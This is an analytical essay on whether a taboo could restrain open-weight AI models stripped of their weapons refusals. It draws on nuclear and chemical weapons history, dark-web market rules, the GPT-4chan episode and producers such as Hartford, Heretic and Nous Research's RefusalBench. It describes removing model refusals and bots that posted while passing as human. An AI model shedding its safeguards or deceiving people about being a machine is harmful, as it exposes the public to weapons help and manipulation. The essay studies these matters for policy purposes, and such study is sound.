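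Even so, OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss is now out of date as a guide to open-weight models in general. In July 2025 the company began treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as having reached High capability in biology and chemistry. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matches the general ability of a model released five months later. General ability is not the same as skill in biology, but some open-weight model has quite possibly crossed the High threshold, which gpt-oss did not.

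### Is the information already public?

A common objection is that removing a model's refusals does no extra harm, because anyone determined enough can already find the same information online or in a library. The laboratory trial gives this objection some support. Nearly all of its participants failed despite having access to the whole internet, and a chatbot did not noticeably change that. If the main obstacle is hands-on skill, written information from any source will not remove it quickly.

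The reply is that a chatbot can make a difference even when every fact is public, because it can tutor the user, while a search engine only returns documents. It gathers scattered material, explains it at the user's level, answers follow-up questions at any hour and helps work out why a step failed. It may also encourage somebody who would otherwise have given up. When the model runs on a private computer, no company has a record of the questions.

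Zhang's result supports the tutor argument, since the comparison group also had the internet. The further progress that Hong and colleagues' participants made with AI supports it too. But they had the AI tutor for eight weeks, sent it an average of 23 messages a day, and gained little in completed work. Even a patient tutor may be of limited use if it is often wrong and the student can't tell.

Which side is right therefore depends largely on who is asking. Complete beginners seem to fail at the lab work with or without AI. A state weapons programme has its own specialists and can train or alter models itself. The tutor argument is strongest for people in between, such as someone with a scientific degree who is working outside their own field and has no colleague they could safely ask. Such a person could check many of the answers and would have good reason to want a model that neither refuses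 nor reports them. None of these trials measured how much an uncensored model would help that person.

### How much the norm has to protect

On this evidence, most uncensored models matter very little for weapons, and a norm that condemned them all would mostly affect role-play, general chat and coding. Altered copies of the few strongest open-weight models matter more, but they usually need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them.

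Wallace and colleagues doubt that this limit will last. They think even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. Because a released model cannot be recalled, a norm that forms only after an altered model has helped with a real attack would come too late for that model. The case for the norm therefore depends more on what open-weight models will be able to do in a year or two than on what they are known to have done.

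They also point to a weakness in the kind of reasoning that supported their own release. If each developer asks only whether its model adds much to what is already available, a series of small steps can bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release standing out. Whoever strips the refusals from a new model can also usually say that something similar is already on the hub, so a norm that judged each upload only by what it added would excuse nearly all of them.

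## Can stigma work on people who cannot be identified?

A taboo can hold people back in two ways. One is fear that others will see the act, trace it to them and condemn it, and that they will then lose something they value, such as allies, customers or good standing. This fear depends on every one of those steps, so a person whom nobody can see or name has little to be afraid of. The other is conviction, which grows over time as some people come to find the act wrong or even unthinkable. They would not do it even if nobody could ever find out, but people who never accepted the norm have no such conviction to restrain them.

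Both played a part in the taboos on nuclear and chemical weapons, and much of the restraint depended on the people concerned being few and easy to identify.

### What held presidents back

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, studied American decisions in four wars in which the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. There was no taboo in 1945, but by 1953 President Eisenhower agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles told the National Security Council that current world opinion ruled out using the bomb. Neither man thought the weapon wrong in itself, but both were weighing the consequences of other people's disapproval.

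Richard Nixon's case is the most relevant to secrecy. In 1969 his advisers planned Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge public protests. Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have held back if he could have used small nuclear weapons secretly, as he had secretly bombed Cambodia. Nixon also had trouble keeping the plan secret. He hid it from his secretaries of state and defence, who argued against it once they knew, and two scientists who advised on the nuclear targets opposed using the weapons.

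For other officials, conviction mattered more. Harry Truman wrote that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. He said that he and his colleagues had thought using them was militarily undesirable and morally unacceptable. Tannenwald finds his claim about world opinion implausible, and a retired official has an obvious motive to remember conscience rather than calculation.

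Officials' refusal even to discuss some options is better evidence. In 1965 the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen described to State Department planners hypothetical devices that would use a nuclear explosion to produce only conventional effects on the target. All of them opposed the idea, and Cohen concluded that the taboo was on the nuclear explosion itself, whatever its effects. By 1991 American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons against Iraq.

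Tannenwald considers the nuclear taboo only part of the explanation. China agreed to a truce in Korea in 1953 before Eisenhower had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and in Vietnam American leaders also feared a wider war with China. But the taboo was strong enough that those who disliked it treated it as an obstacle.

The nuclear taboo also grew up against the wishes of the strongest nuclear power. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces it to protest movements, non-nuclear states at the United Nations, Soviet propaganda, the consciences of individual leaders and the habit of non-use. The taboo's supporters had to defeat a traditional military argument that technology is neutral and only its use can be right or wrong. People who publish AI models make much the same argument today. That history should encourage supporters of a weapons-refusal norm, although the campaigners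 of the 1950s were pressing a handful of governments that had to answer in public.

### Chemical weapons, secrecy and denial

The taboo on chemical weapons began almost by accident. In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, though none yet existed, and they agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. The ban survived the gas attacks of the First World War. According to Price and Tannenwald in *Norms and Deterrence*, it turned out to matter a great deal, because later diplomats could present the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as reaffirming an existing rule.

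In the Second World War the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective and Japan could not have replied in kind. Price and Tannenwald attribute this partly to armies being poorly prepared for chemical warfare. One reason they were unprepared was that legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. A norm can therefore work long before anyone decides whether to use a weapon, by discouraging people from building the equipment and learning the skills.

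In Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Italy broke the taboo against using gas, and Iraq broke it in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of the war, and even then its leaders said they supported the general rule. People behave this way when they fear condemnation but are not convinced that the rule is right. Denial reduced the condemnation Iraq faced, but Iraq kept using gas. Italy's excuse was that Ethiopia did not deserve to be ranked as a civilised nation. Price and Tannenwald argue that the taboo was tied to how "civilised" states treated one another, so it gave weaker protection to people whom those states did not consider civilised.

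A nuclear strike or a large gas attack leaves evidence, and other countries can put pressure on the state responsible through its ambassadors and allies. Someone who questions an uncensored model at home has the secrecy that Nixon lacked and needs fewer helpers. A human adviser might object, as Nixon's scientists did, or go to the police. A model that refuses weapons questions is a smaller obstacle of the same kind, and an uncensored model removes it.

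### When condemnation outweighs the gain

The part of a taboo that depends on fear can be written as a simple condition. Outside pressure is enough to stop someone when

p × C > G

where p is the chance that others identify the person responsible, C is what their condemnation would cost that person, and G is what the person gains from the act compared with the best acceptable alternative. The numbers in the table are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how the condition works.

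| Who (invented example) | p | C | p × C | G | Is pressure enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named company selling a model that will help with weapons | 0.95 | 1,000 | 950 | 200 | Yes |
| Pseudonymous account with many followers publishing such a model | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 30 | Yes, narrowly |
| Private user asking such a model for help at home | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 20 | No |

A company that releases an open-weight model has customers, staff and a bank, and everybody knows its name. Stigma can also affect a pseudonymous account that uploads an uncensored version, because people can easily connect the upload with the account name. It hurts the account's owner less than it would the company, because the owner loses followers, donations and invitations but keeps a job and friends who have never heard of the account.

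The private user would suffer as much as the company if exposed, but exposure is very unlikely. Doubling the severity of the condemnation would therefore do little, since it would raise the expected penalty only from 1 to 2, against a gain of 20. For pressure to work, the chance of discovery would have to rise from one in a thousand to more than one in fifty. That would probably require somebody to monitor what people do on their own computers, which many supporters of the norm would oppose.

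The pseudonymous account is the case where small changes matter. If its owner can start again under a new name and keep half the followers, the loss falls to 25 and the expected loss to 22.5, so pressure no longer exceeds the gain.

Conviction adds a term that does not depend on discovery. Call it M, for what the act would cost someone in their own eyes. The condition becomes

p × C + M > G

and a private user with an M of 25 would now hold back, since 1 + 25 is more than 20. By his own account McNamara's M was large. Nixon's seems to have been close to zero.

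People who want to carry out a chemical attack probably have a low M and a high G, so conviction works best on those who were least likely to do harm. It may still influence people who are only curious, or a producer who has never considered how others might use a model. In practice, people respond to how likely they think they are to be discovered. They may hold back because they wrongly think the police can see every download, or go ahead because they wrongly think nobody can identify them.

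### What a false name is worth

Communities can punish people without knowing who they are. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) models a population whose members keep meeting new partners and can each gain by cheating them. A victim may never meet the cheat again, so other members have to do the punishing. Kandori showed that members can keep everyone honest if each carries a visible label, such as good or bad standing, that changes with their conduct. The label does not have to reveal a legal name.

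He also studied a population without labels, where people know only how their own partners have treated them. Cooperation can survive there if anyone who is cheated starts cheating too, because the cheating spreads and eventually reaches the person who began it. But this threat is hard to sustain in a large population, and a single lapse can ruin cooperation for everybody.

An account on a model hub is a label in Kandori's sense, because it displays followers, download counts and past uploads. A norm among producers can therefore survive pseudonymity, which shields them from the disapproval of neighbours and employers but not of other producers. Those with the most popular accounts have the most to lose. But the many producers with a single model have little standing to protect and can open a new account for free, and private users have no label at all.

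Kandori's model also fits the weapons-refusal norm badly because of who is harmed. In his model, cheats harm other members of the community, who then have their own reason to enforce the rule. If a producer's AI model helped somebody make a weapon, most of the victims would be outside the community. Other producers would have to punish the offender out of principle, or because they feared that governments and hubs would blame all of them.

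### Anonymity inside a group

*Deindividuation and Antinormative Behavior* (Postmes and Spears, 1998), which combined the results of 60 studies, found that anonymous people tended to conform more closely to the norms of their particular group or situation, including where these differed from the norms of society at large. It found little support for the common view that anonymity makes people behave worse because they lose their sense of themselves in the crowd.

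Many of the people who make and share uncensored models regard a refusal as a defect or an insult to the user. If "no refusals" is the group's central norm, anonymity may strengthen it, and a producer who kept refusals on weapons might seem to be the one breaking the rules. Condemnation from outsiders could even raise a producer's standing. In the worked example, suppose that defying critics wins the pseudonymous account new followers worth 20. Its gain rises from 30 to 50, which exceeds the expected cost of 45, so the same condemnation no longer deters it.

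But if members of the group also despise weapons work, anonymity should not end that rule either, because members would be following a rule of their own. Outsiders would then do better to support the members who already uphold it than to condemn the whole community, which would give members a reason to unite against them. Theory cannot settle which of these situations exists. Answering that requires evidence about what producers actually do about weapons and whether other anonymous communities have kept such rules.

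The 1998 finding, which concerns people who have a group in mind, also has limits here. Someone alone with a model may belong to no community whose opinion matters to them, or may identify with an extremist group whose norms favour an attack.

### What condemnation did to GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube channel, published an altered model under his own name that many researchers found indefensible. The fullest account is a critical essay by Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022). Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users express racist and extremist views. Bots running on the result, GPT-4chan, wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board over a few days while passing as human. Kilcher then released a video about the project and put the model on Hugging Face. The harm at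 issue was hate speech, but Kilcher acted much like a producer in that he altered an open-weight model and made it available to everyone.

Criticism began at once. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer accepted that someone might build and test such a model but asked why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, argued there that the model should not be freely available. Kilcher asked her for a concrete example of harm that people could not already cause with older public models. According to Fortune, he complained that he had asked twice and that she was ignoring him.

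Kilcher's reply shows how weak the norm was. Tannenwald measures a taboo partly by who has to justify themselves. In 1945 it was the few officials who doubted the bomb, while by the Vietnam War it was anyone who wanted even to think about using it. Kilcher could still put the burden of justification on his critics. Another user of the hub compared a model to a knife, which can hurt people or protect them. Supporters of the nuclear taboo had to overcome the same argument that technology is neutral.

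Hugging Face then changed its position twice. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first kept the model up, provided that Kilcher's page and video carried clear warnings and that visitors could not try it in their browsers. Users objected that people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times. By 7 June, four days after the video, the company had rushed out a feature for restricting access, and soon afterwards it blocked downloads altogether.

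The company's staff explained the decision in *Conditions for availability*, a second discussion on the same page. They had looked into the model because the community had spoken out, and they could find no licence or access form that would ensure people used it only for research. Those who wanted the model available now had to make the case for it. Gorwa and Veale (2024) point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that Hugging Face had no content policy covering such a case, so public criticism did what a written rule might have done. A staff member also admitted that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release, and that the company should have asked him to wait.

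On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, and hundreds of researchers and developers signed it. The signers accepted that someone could have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, but they objected to letting the bots post deceptively. Hugging Face had already blocked the model, so the statement cannot have caused that. It may have discouraged imitators, but nobody seems to have measured this.

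Condemnation had much less effect on Kilcher. He used his own name, so he was certain to be identified, and messages on his chat server show that he partly expected the hostile reaction. His audience mostly approved. The video drew 143,000 views and became his fifth most watched, although he took no advertising money from it. He joked on Twitter that AI ethics people were just angry that he had "Rick rolled" (pranked) them. Kurenkov doubted that criticism does much good when its target expected or wanted a controversy, though he thought it could still inform other people.

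Critics also faced consequences. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. A norm that relies on volunteers to speak out weakens if doing so brings abuse, and the condition above does not account for this. Kilcher kept his place in the field. His Hugging Face profile later listed the blocked model alongside a research paper and membership of OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot. This may have been fair, since critics such as Kurenkov had objected to one project and praised much of his other work.

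Condemnation also did not recover the copies. People had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before the block, and several of them made it available elsewhere.

A model that helped with weapons of mass destruction would probably find fewer defenders than GPT-4chan, which most commenters on Reddit and Hacker News seem to have liked. A named person who published such a model would therefore face a stronger backlash than Kilcher did. But the researchers found out about GPT-4chan because Kilcher made a video about it. If an unknown account had uploaded the same files under a dull title, they might never have signed a statement condemning it.

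## Have anonymous communities kept rules against the worst uses?

Kandori's model shows that people who know each other only by labels can in principle enforce a rule. Some drug markets on the dark web have tried this by banning weapons and the opioid fentanyl, and some criminal hacking forums have banned advertisements for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. These bans changed what members did openly more than they reduced the trade, and the people who made them often had business reasons.

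### Drug markets

People reach the dark web through software that hides where they are. Markets there work much like eBay, with sellers listing goods under account names, buyers leaving ratings, and administrators taking a commission. *Ordinary people, criminals, addicts and recreational users*, a Swedish study of people sentenced for buying drugs online, notes that the operators also settle disputes, for example over orders that never arrived. Ratings and dispute settlement provide much of the trust that comes from knowing the other person in an ordinary drug deal.

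Silk Road was the largest anonymous online market from February 2011 to October 2013. Christin's *Traveling the Silk Road* quotes its guide for sellers, which banned anything meant to harm or defraud, including stolen credit cards, assassinations and weapons of any kind, but not narcotics. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Silk Road (marketplace)* also lists weapons of mass destruction among the banned goods, but hardly any seller could supply them, so that ban was easy to keep. The site also lost little business by banning guns, since a sister site, The Armory, sold them during 2012 and closed because too few people wanted them. Even so, Zajacz (2022), in *Silk Road*, concluded that the site's norms were too weak to control the behaviour that its anonymity allowed.

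Fentanyl was a harder test, because many sellers dealt in it. In 2017, 122 sellers advertised it on AlphaBay, another large market, about half as many as sold heroin there. According to the security company Flashpoint, a medium-sized market was among the first to ban the drug in 2016, and a market called Hansa followed in July 2017.

Dutch police had secretly been running Hansa since 20 June. Petra Haandrikman, who led the police team, told KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site, that one of Hansa's own staff or moderators had started the discussion about fentanyl. The police also gave their opinion, and users strongly supported the ban. She also said that Hansa users had defended the site for teaching newcomers from AlphaBay its etiquette, which ruled out firearms and child abuse material. Moderators and users therefore seem to have cared about the rules. But the police made the final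 decision, so nobody can tell whether Hansa's original owners would have given up their commission on fentanyl.

In December 2018 Britain's National Crime Agency said that major suppliers had begun dropping fentanyl voluntarily and now considered it too risky to trade, like mass-casualty firearms and explosives. Townsend (2018), in *Dark web dealers voluntarily ban deadly fentanyl*, reported that, according to agency official Vince O'Brien, the operators appeared to have made a commercial decision. The Independent attributed the change to the number of deaths linked to the drug. Both explanations could be right, since deaths bring police attention and lose sellers customers.

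The bans did not end the trade. *Fentanyl availability on darknet markets*, an Australian study of several popular markets from January to March 2019, found 303 sellers offering fentanyl or its chemical relatives. These drugs accounted for 1,118 of 127,541 drug listings, or about 0.9 per cent. Because the study covers only three months, it cannot show whether the share had been higher before. *Decoding hidden darknet networks* examined a later version of AlphaBay, whose rules prohibited fentanyl. Sellers there mostly offered it covertly, and some sold other drugs that contained it.

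By June 2025 most anonymous drug markets apparently had a rule against fentanyl. When police arrested the administrator of a market called Archetyp, Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025) described it as one of the only platforms that allowed fentanyl and other synthetic opioids. That is hard to reconcile with an earlier survey of listings. *Price of Nitazenes for Sale on Cryptomarkets and Surface Web Shops* (Man, Barratt and colleagues, 2026) found nitazenes, a class of opioids that includes some stronger than fentanyl, on 29 of 34 English-language markets between October 2021 and September 2024. A single listing was enough to count a market, and administrators may have deleted some listings quickly. But the researchers identified the listings by the drugs' names in the titles, so these sellers did little to hide what they were selling. The rules may have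 named fentanyl and left out newer drugs, operators may not have enforced them, or operators may have tightened them after 2024, when the number of nitazene listings began to fall.

### Hacking forums after the Colonial Pipeline attack

In May 2021 a ransomware group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the fuel for the US East Coast. The six-day outage caused shortages, and President Biden hinted at action against such groups. DarkSide and many of its rivals supplied ransomware to affiliates, who carried out attacks and shared the proceeds. The groups found many of these affiliates through forums.

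XSS, a Russian-language forum and one of the two main places for ransomware recruiting, banned it on 13 May 2021. The Record's *Popular hacking forum bans ransomware ads* (2021) reports that the ban covered affiliate schemes and the sale or rental of ransomware. The forum's administrator called the ransomware community greedy and toxic and complained of "hype" and "noise". According to The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads*, the Exploit forum issued a similar ban a day later, and the Raid forum a few hours after that. *Ransomware ads now also banned on Exploit cybercrime forum* reports that Exploit's operators said indiscriminate attacks attract "a lot of attention".

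Their fear had some basis. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that DarkSide announced it was closing after somebody seized its servers and emptied the account it used to pay affiliates. The United States denied any role in the group's closure.

Within minutes of the XSS announcement, a representative of another group, REvil, replied that the group would leave the forum and continue in private. A private group relies on referrals and affiliates it already knows, so established groups could do without public advertising more easily than new ones. The forums also did not enforce their bans very well. In July Flashpoint found that Exploit was still the top source of ransomware advertising, which was also common on XSS. CyberScoop had warned in May that ransomware operators often issue self-serving publicity (*Russian cybercrime forum XSS claims to ban ransomware following Colonial Pipeline hack*).

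### Promises to spare hospitals

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the news site BleepingComputer asked several ransomware groups whether they would keep attacking hospitals. DoppelPaymer said it avoided them and would unlock their files for free if it hit one by mistake. Maze promised to leave medical organisations alone until the pandemic had stabilised. Clop claimed it had never attacked a hospital. Ryuk and REvil did not reply.

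Maze's promise was in doubt almost at once. SC Media's *Some cybercriminals consider laying off health care targets amid COVID-19 crisis* reported that Maze claimed on its own website to have hit a British medical research company, Hammersmith Medicines Research, on 16 March. The attack came two days before the promises became news, so it did not break Maze's promise, but continuing to boast about it hardly fitted with the promise. *Hospital and Healthcare Company Ransomware Attacks Increasing During COVID-19 Pandemic* (Melendres, Chakravarty and Eckert-Fong, 2020) reported that in early April Interpol warned its 194 member countries of a significant increase in attempted ransomware attacks on organisations fighting the virus. In December, Beshar and Lute (2020) wrote in Fortune that the ceasefire was long over, if it had ever been real.

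None of this proves that DoppelPaymer or Clop broke its promise, because groups that had promised nothing may have carried out the attacks. TechTarget noted that it was unclear how much control a group that supplies ransomware to affiliates has over whom they attack. Hospitals were also tempting targets because they cannot work for long without their records. *Attacks on Healthcare*, a memo from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, says that this puts them under immediate pressure to pay.

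The groups gave up little by making the promises and gained some favourable publicity. In the same statement, Maze offered "exclusive discounts" to commercial victims. Ian Thornton-Trump, a security executive at the firm Cyjax, told CPO Magazine that the groups were protecting themselves, since an attack on a hospital during the crisis would bring a disproportionate response.

### Amateur biologists and gun designers

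Amateur biologists are a useful contrast because most are not anonymous and most of what they do is legal. In 2011 the network DIYbio.org held two congresses to write codes of ethics, one in London with delegates from five European countries and one in San Francisco with groups from six North American laboratories and clubs. The European code, published by DIYbio (2011), says biotechnology "must only be used for peaceful purposes" and asks members to remain accountable for upholding the code. The North American code uses "should" instead of "must" and has no clause on accountability. Neither code sets a penalty. DIYbio's *Code of Ethics* calls the codes aspirational, notes that nobody has formally revised them since 2011, and invites readers to adapt them.

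According to the Wilson Center, an American research institute, a public debate over whether amateur biology was a security threat pushed the movement to prove that it had ethical oversight, which gave the network's members a reason besides conviction to write the codes. Shared laboratories such as Genspace in Brooklyn, where members work in the same room under experienced mentors, probably restrain people more than the codes do. The Royal Society of Biology credits the community with a culture of responsibility but also says that people often overstate the link between amateurs' projects and the skill to make biological weapons. If few amateurs could make such a weapon, the fact that none has is weak evidence that the codes work.

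Designers of 3D-printed guns have the skill to make weapons, but their best-known group, Deterrence Dispensed, opposed restricting access to them. Its founder, who called himself JStark, believed that owning firearms was a human right and designed a gun called the FGC-9 so that anyone in the world could make one without regulated parts. That aim was incompatible with a rule about who should have the designs. According to *Behind the Mask* (2023), by the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation in London, the gun has since turned up on five continents, in the hands of hobbyists, organised criminals, insurgents and terrorists. *Printing Terror*, in a West Point journal, lists 35 incidents worldwide in which right-wing extremists used printed firearms. JStark has died, but the group is still active.

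Outside pressure did not create such a rule. In 2019 Reddit closed a forum of more than 4,000 users that shared gun designs, after Twitter and YouTube had closed the group's accounts. Its leader, known as IvanTheTroll, wrote that "filling me with spite only makes me work harder" (The Trace, 2019). The designers do have norms about honesty and about protecting bystanders from the courts, which they enforce with criticism. According to GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, one designer allegedly gave another person's address as his own in a lawsuit brought by the gun-control group Everytown, and others criticised him for possibly implicating a stranger. Designers also quarrel over who may share whose designs.

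### Conviction, police and trade

| Community | Rule | Who could punish a breach | What followed | Likely main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug markets, on weapons | No weapons or assassinations | Administrators | The ban cost Silk Road little, because few buyers wanted guns | Mixed, some conviction |
| Drug markets, on fentanyl | No fentanyl | Administrators | Sellers continued covertly, and newer opioids spread | Police attention and trade |
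| Hacking forums | No ransomware advertising | Administrators | Some groups went private, others kept advertising | Police attention |
| Ransomware groups | Spare hospitals | Group leaders, over their affiliates | Attacks on hospitals rose | Police attention and publicity |
| Amateur biologists | Peaceful purposes only | Nobody formally; shared laboratories in practice | The codes have stood unrevised since 2011 | Conviction, plus fear of regulation |
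| Gun designers | None on who may use a design | Nobody | Extremists and criminals used the designs | Conviction that everyone should have them |

It is hard to infer criminals' motives from their announcements. A market owner may claim moral reasons to look respectable, or business reasons to avoid looking soft. The scope and timing of the rules are better evidence. Ransomware had been damaging hospitals, councils and companies for years before the Colonial Pipeline attack, but the forums banned its advertising only when that attack drew government attention. Someone who banned fentanyl because it kills buyers would have the same reason to ban nitazenes, yet most markets sold nitazenes.

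Ordinary members have shown conviction more clearly than owners have. Hansa's users supported a ban on fentanyl, though it earned them nothing and removed a drug some of them could buy. But they also had a personal stake, since fentanyl hidden in another drug might kill them. Producers of uncensored models have no similar stake, because the victims of a weapon would mostly be outsiders.

### What made the rules hold

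To enforce a rule, a community needs someone who can remove people who break it. Hansa's and XSS's administrators could delete a listing or close an account, but JStark's network had no administrator who could take back a design. Removal also has to be a real loss, which depends on what the account is worth.

Sellers may have less reason to obey a market's rules when they expect it to close soon, and police and fraudulent owners often close markets without warning. In an invented example, an account that earns 200 a week is worth about 10,400 to a seller who expects it to last a year. If listing a banned drug carries a 10 per cent chance of expulsion, the expected loss is about 1,040, which is more than the 600 the seller would gain from the listing. If the seller expects the market to vanish in ten weeks, the account is worth 2,000 and the expected loss is 200, so the seller would gain by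 breaking the rule. Haandrikman said the operation aimed to break users' trust in the dark web. That made sense for catching dealers, but it also lowered the value of a good record on any one site. *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, which followed 12 markets through 2019, found signs of deterrence after closures, but also of sellers moving elsewhere or switching drugs.

Repeated dealing matters for the same reason. A drug seller needs new buyers every week and a ransomware group needs affiliates, so both must keep returning to places where others can exclude them. Rules also hold better when members lose little by following them, as seems true of Silk Road's ban on guns, and when breaches are easy to see. A listing titled "fentanyl" is easy to spot, but heroin mixed with fentanyl looks like any other heroin.

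### Producers, moderators and people working alone

Hugging Face's moderators can delete content and expel users, as market administrators could. The most popular producers have accounts worth keeping, and the main redistributors deal with the same people again and again. The largest redistributing team works from public requests, so it could refuse some as easily as Hansa's moderators could delete a listing. Operators of hosted services resemble market administrators even more, since customers must return for every answer. Most of these people would also lose little under a rule against weapons help, because hardly any producers advertise it. Producers with only one model have less reason to follow such a rule, like sellers who expect the market to close next week.

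Yet fentanyl was a separate product, so when drug markets banned it, a seller could delete that listing and keep selling everything else. Weapons help comes inside a general model, and a producer would have to work deliberately to keep the model's refusals on weapons while removing its other refusals. Others would have to test the model to find out whether the producer had done this, because the model's page might look the same either way.

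Incomplete compliance also matters more for weapons of mass destruction than for drugs. A ban that halves fentanyl sales saves lives even though hundreds of sellers continue. But if only half of producers obeyed a norm against AI help with weapons, there would still be plenty of altered copies of models for anyone who wanted one.

Above all, somebody who has downloaded a model can use it alone on a laptop, without a partner or a market, so every feature that supported the rules in these communities is missing. REvil could leave a forum, but it still needed affiliates to carry out attacks and victims who would pay. Drug users have to buy again. Gun designs are the closest comparison because a file works for whoever has it, and the only restraint left there was on the people who publish them.

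A would-be attacker using such a model still has to get materials and equipment, usually from suppliers who can ask questions and refuse a sale regardless of the model's output.

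## Do the makers of uncensored models draw a line at weapons?

The best-known makers of uncensored models hardly mention weapons of mass destruction in the essays, interviews and technical reports where they explain themselves. They discuss novels, role-play, hacking and who should control a computer. When they set limits, these mostly concern children and suicide.

### Hartford's essay and what followed

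Eric Hartford, who created the popular Dolphin models, gave his reasons for uncensoring models in a 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*. The open models of the time learned from ChatGPT's answers, and he thought their refusals reflected the American popular culture and liberal political slant they had absorbed. He argued that other countries, parties and religions deserved models of their own. He also complained that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, and said that a program on his own computer should not argue with him.

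He also made a practical argument, which he called composable alignment, where alignment means training a model to follow particular values. He wrote that people who want to give a model their own values need to start from one that does not already have someone else's.

In the essay, Hartford wrote that it was good that popular public chatbots refuse dangerous questions, and that spreading bomb-making information "is not a worthy goal". But he also wrote that wanting to know how to build a bomb is "completely different from actually building and using one", and that the knowledge is not illegal. He therefore drew the moral line between knowing how to build a bomb and building or using one, which would allow a private model to answer. He described removing as many refusals as he could find, with no exception for bombs, and ended by telling readers that they were responsible for what they did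 with the output, as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter.

He was thinking of ordinary explosives, and the essay does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That omission was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now, because the models the essay lists were small, early open-weight chatbots that probably could not have helped much with such weapons.

In a second post, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford printed objections he had asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write, saying that his human opponents tended towards "shrill demagoguery". One objection was that if every group deserves its own model, so does an extremist group. He then had GPT-4 reply that the police should deal with extremists and the law should punish misuse. Hartford thought both sides had some validity but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct". Punishing misuse afterwards is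 a reasonable answer to harassment or fraud, but a poor one to an attack that could kill thousands of people, particularly if the attacker does not expect to survive.

His later work suggests that his position has not changed much. He made the Dolphin version that Venice.ai commissioned, which by Venice's own figure almost never refuses. It is therefore unlikely to refuse a whole category of requests, such as those about weapons, unless Venice's test contained hardly any weapons questions. The technology news site 404 Media reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had given him a grant so that he could continue his work without having to earn a return. A producer with a public name and well-known backers has something to lose, but these backers evidently did not think that removing refusals was shameful.

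### Weidmann and the prolific accounts

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, makes a more political argument. In the NPR story carried by WXXI News, he compared an AI model to a search engine and described criminal use as "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He objected that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, and said this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He wants Heretic to stay available if sites such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models, and is preparing for that possibility. He makes no exception for weapons in his published remarks in that story or in The Irish Times.

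His choices matter more than those of someone who uploads a single model, because Heretic's default settings affect what hundreds of other producers publish. If Heretic left refusals about weapons in place by default, many producers might never change the setting. But it is uncertain whether a tool can cleanly separate those refusals from the rest, and anyone could modify the program to remove the exception.

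Most producers have written no essays and given no interviews, so their model pages are the only place where they might state a limit. Prolific accounts commonly warn there that the model may produce harmful text and that the user is responsible for it. One producer in the 10a Labs survey used Heretic to alter models from 72 families in 79 days. At that speed, the producer is unlikely to have decided for each model which refusals should stay.

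An author whose page does not mention weapons is not necessarily indifferent to them. The author may think the model is too weak to help, or that the criminal law is too obvious to repeat. Some may avoid the subject because a sentence about weapons could attract the wrong people. The model's behavior is better evidence. The two abliterated models that Tech Against Terrorism tested complied with most or all of its requests, so their makers had kept few refusals, or none, though we can't tell from this whether they had ever thought about weapons.

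### Which refusals Nous Research counts as right

Nous Research, a company that publishes open-weight models, has made its choices more explicit than most. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of "neutrally-aligned" models that the team trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. To measure how often the models refuse, the team built RefusalBench, a test of 166 prompts covering 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was a refusal.

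A model gains credit for answering in 29 of the categories and for refusing in the other three, which are harm specific to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. Weapons are not among those three. Because the team chose its categories from what leading models usually refuse, weapons are very probably among the 29 in which a model scores higher for helping.

The largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1 when it reasoned in writing before answering and 43.2 when it did not. Llama 3.1, the model it came from, scored 21.7, and GPT-5 scored 11.34. But xAI's Grok 4, an ordinary closed commercial model, scored 51.3, so on this test it answered about as readily as a model its makers designed to refuse less. Hermes 4 also refuses more than its reputation might suggest. Even at 57.1, it gave the unwanted response to more than four in ten prompts, and most of those responses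 must have been refusals, since only three categories reward refusing.

RefusalBench is limited evidence of Nous Research's intentions. The headline scores combine all 32 categories, so they do not show whether Hermes 4 reliably refuses in the three where the team wanted refusals. The judge looked for refusals and did not check whether answers were correct. Teknium and colleagues present RefusalBench as a test and do not claim to have trained the models on it.

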